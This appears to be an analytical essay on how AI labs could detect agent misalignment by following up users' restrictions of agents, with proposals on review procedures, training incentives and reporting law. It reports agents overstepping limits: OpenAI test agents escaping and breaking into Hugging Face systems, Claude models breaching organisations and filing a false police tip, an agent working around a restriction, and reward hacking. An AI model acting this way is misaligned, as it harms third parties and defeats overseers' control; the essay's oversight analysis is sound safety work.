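| 8 July | Agents got internet access again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |

This was not silent de-scoping, because responders opened a security incident and kept records. On 6 July OpenAI also told the maker of the affected software about the flaw that agents had exploited. The company had fixed a software problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing, and the company had not yet recognised that there was a problem with its models.

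The mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. These were cybersecurity tests, which are meant to elicit some attacking behaviour, and the agents later escaped through a different flaw. A better explanation of the first compromise might not have revealed that flaw, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to pause the tests for longer than a day or two, since the agents were likely to look for another way out.

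OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both accounts of the earlier decisions rest on OpenAI's own investigation. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The outside review therefore covered only the period after the restrictions were in place.

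OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so a new incident would be a better test.

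### Misbehaviour that took months to find

Anthropic has instead had trouble finding the right records among a very large number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the security tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

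Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan passed 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, and the company found it partly because an outside organisation was going to look at related material.

Another case also took months to reach the people affected. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic told them about it on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from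 Anthropic AI* (2026)), 81 days after Claude submitted it. It is unclear how much of that time Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much it spent deciding what to do.

When a customer has just forbidden an agent to delete files, the agent's maker has a reason to examine that session instead of searching hundreds of millions. Tracking users' restrictions would not replace reviewing transcripts, however. It would have missed the false tip, because no customer was there to restrict the agent.

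Labs may be tempted to treat misalignment in customers' use as less urgent than in their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use than in internal use, and devotes an appendix to how the company monitors internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

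The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing. Still, if a lab's own methods can't confidently rule out misalignment, it should want more evidence from customers, who give agents a much wider range of work than employees do. Even if Anthropic is right about where a catastrophe would start, it could learn a lot about its models' tendencies from an incident like an agent deleting a customer's folder.

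### A procedure for following up restrictions

The following procedure is a proposal that no lab is known to use. It starts with a group of similar restrictions because a single restriction is weak evidence of misalignment.

| Step | Who owns it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a cluster of restrictions | Product data team | An alert naming the kind of action and the model version |
| Ask users for consent to inspect the preceding session | Privacy and support teams | A set of sessions that reviewers may read |
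| Classify the cause | Alignment researchers, with help from security staff | A cause for each session, or "unclear" |
| Compare model versions | Evaluation team | A test of whether the new version behaves differently |
| Escalate | A named incident lead | A decision to do nothing, add a safeguard, or pause or withdraw the version |
| Tell the user what was found | Support team | A short explanation and advice about the user's settings |

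Suppose that in a normal week 40 users of a model interrupt the agent or undo something it did, and soon afterward forbid it to delete files. A week after a new version comes out, 60 do. The data team first checks whether restrictions also rose among users who still have the older version. If they did, the likely cause is a news story or a change to the product, and the team can look into that before anyone reads a customer's session.

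If only the new version is affected, the privacy team asks the 60 users whether reviewers may look at what happened before the restriction. The request should identify the session, list who would read it and state how long the company would keep it. Refusing should have no effect on the user's account. On a business account, an administrator may have to agree too.

Say that 20 users agree. Two reviewers independently classify each session and find nine cases of overreach, six capability failures and five restrictions with some other cause. About 40 restrictions would have happened anyway, so some of the nine probably have nothing to do with the new version. The reviewers therefore look for a pattern among the nine, such as several cases in which the agent deleted files it hadn't created.

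Labs should also check whether their own instructions caused the problem. After one alert from its internal monitor, OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. Rewriting the instructions was easier than fixing the model, and it made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

If the users also agreed to share the relevant files, the evaluation team can then rebuild the nine sessions as tests and run each one 20 times on both versions. Suppose the new version overreaches in 40 of its 180 runs and the old version in 10. If the 40 are spread over most of the nine tests, the new version is probably worse at respecting this limit. If 35 of them come from a single test, the team may have found only one strange task. Because both versions get the same tasks, this comparison works even if their users do different kinds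 of work.

The incident lead needs the authority to delay a release and should decide whom to tell outside the company, including whether to send an anonymised account to an incident database. Someone must also approve any return to normal, and OpenAI is now explicitly assigning that decision. The principle behind a 30-minute limit could apply here with a longer deadline, because this pattern builds up over days. For example, if nobody can explain the cluster within a week, the lab could pause the rollout to more users until somebody can.

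Telling the user what the lab found could increase reporting, because a user who expects a report to disappear has little reason to write one. A reply might explain that the agent had deleted files it didn't create, that eight other sessions showed the same fault, and that the deny rule is still a good idea for now. That user would then have more reason to think that reporting the next problem could lead to a fix.

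### Objections to the procedure

#### False alarms

A maker would have to watch many counts at once. Suppose it tracks 200 combinations of action, product and model version, each with an average of 40 restrictions a week, and investigates any that reach 60. If restrictions were independent, random variation alone would push a given count that high about 0.2% of the time. Over a year that makes

200 × 52 × 0.0019 ≈ 20

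false alarms. If each leads two reviewers to read 20 sessions for half an hour apiece, the total is 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's work. A large lab can afford that.

Real restrictions aren't independent, because one administrator can change hundreds of accounts and one popular post can alarm thousands of users. The data team would have to count an administrator's change once and compare versions before starting an investigation, or it would get far more than 20 false alarms.

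The threshold would also miss real problems. If a new version raised the average from 40 to 50, the count would reach 60 in only about 9% of weeks, so the maker would have only slightly better than even odds of noticing within two months. Checking four-week totals as well would catch more of these increases. A rare but serious failure might never produce a cluster, so any case of severe harm should go straight to the reviewers, even if it affects only one user.

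#### Surveillance

A user who has just reduced an agent's access to their files may dislike being asked to show those files to the agent's maker. Some users would also be disturbed to learn that the maker had noticed the change. The product's settings should therefore explain in advance that the maker counts these restrictions, and let users opt out.

For users who won't share a session, the request could include one optional question about what happened. The answer would be weaker evidence than a transcript, but asking for it would be much less intrusive. The data would still leave out people who refuse both, and they may have the most sensitive work.

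Labs already run automated checks on many sessions, so users wouldn't have guaranteed privacy even if labs did nothing about silent de-scoping. Investigating it would add the risk that lab employees read more of those sessions. For ordinary failures, it seems a reasonable compromise to let employees read only sessions linked to a cluster of de-scoping cases, with the user's agreement each time.

#### Restrictions as lost usage

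A team with growth targets sees reduced usage when a customer stops an agent from deleting files or sending email. The obvious commercial response is to invite the customer to restore full access. If the customer did so, usage would rise, and the restriction, which may have been a sign of misalignment, would be gone before anyone had investigated it.

There is no public evidence that a lab has done this in response to restrictions. But the incentive exists, and it is a good reason to have people who aren't judged on usage or the release date do the classification. It would also help to have a rule that nobody encourages affected users to loosen their settings until the reviewers have classified the cluster.

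Restricting an agent isn't necessarily bad for its maker's business. A customer who keeps the agent away from live databases may go on paying for years, while one who loses a database may leave. The maker could test this by comparing how long the two kinds of customer stay, and the results might persuade a growth team more than an appeal to safety would.

#### Training agents to avoid restrictions

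The most serious objection to measuring how often users restrict an agent is that a lab could then reward models for keeping the number low. A model could earn that reward by overreaching less, which is the aim, but also by refusing difficult work, reassuring users that everything went well, or overreaching where users won't notice.

Training can accidentally reinforce the wrong behaviour. Axios reports that OpenAI found some models had received rewards after completing tasks by unintended methods. Anthropic responded to the false police tip and similar cases by changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. That is a sensible response, but its success depends on whether the training rewards respect for limits or merely the absence of a complaint.

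A lab can keep the number of restrictions users place on an agent out of its training rewards and use confirmed cases to write tests instead, holding some of those tests back from training. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the lab tries several versions of an agent on customers and releases the one with the fewest restrictions, it is still selecting for agents that users don't restrict, whether the reasons are good or bad.

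Labs can check whether a fall in restrictions reflects better behavior by having reviewers read randomly chosen sessions, if users have agreed to this. If restrictions fall by half after a new round of training but reviewers find overreach just as often, the agent has become harder to catch or users have become less attentive. If both figures fall by half, the improvement is probably real. Labs should do this check even when restrictions look reassuringly low, although the expense will be hardest to justify then.

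### Agents that learn from refusals

Another approach is to let the agent adjust to each user. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask permission. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

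Hedwig calculates a score for each proposed action from 13 pieces of information, including the size of the change, its possible reach, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The score determines whether the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead but mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask. Each decision by the developer adjusts the weights in this score. For example, three denials involving one file make Hedwig more likely to ask about similar changes, while five approvals elsewhere make it less likely to ask there. Developers can also set absolute rules, which the program enforces regardless of the model's output.

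Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. The tasks involved 11 file changes. An AI judge decided the cautious developer would want to approve four of them, and Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Four required questions are far too few to establish a general advantage, and no real developer took part in this comparison.

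Hedwig would make de-scoping easier, because a few denials could tighten the agent's limits without the user opening a settings file. It would also make de-scoping harder for the agent's maker to notice, because it stores what it learns separately for each project and treats a denial as information about the developer's preferences. If a thousand developers deny the same kind of deletion, a thousand copies may become more careful while the underlying model stays the same. A maker that adopted Hedwig's approach could still detect the pattern by collecting, with permission, a count of how often the agent's limits had tightened for each kind of action.

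Learning from approvals is riskier. In the comparison, a developer who had approved at least 90% of past requests counted as wanting fewer questions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of requests, so a similar rule could put many ordinary users in that group, including those who click "yes" without reading.

In Yan's simulation, participants approved most of the overreach that their own "ask" rules had caught. An agent that learned from those approvals could stop asking about actions its user had wanted to review. Hedwig's other inputs, such as security sensitivity, might prevent some of this, and Yan's participants were not software developers. Even so, an agent should probably need much stronger evidence to relax a limit than to tighten one.

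### Is a lab obliged to report restrictions?

AI labs probably do not have to report silent de-scoping if nobody has recorded any harm. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their results. These include death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deleted company database might qualify as serious harm to property, but a deny rule that a user added after discarding some unwanted edits would not.

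California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. One of its categories requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that edits the wrong project falls far short of that standard.

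Much of what the public knows about these events therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face incident. The California law also gives labs an incentive not to investigate a cluster of restrictions, because they might find an incident that they would have to report within 15 days of discovering it.
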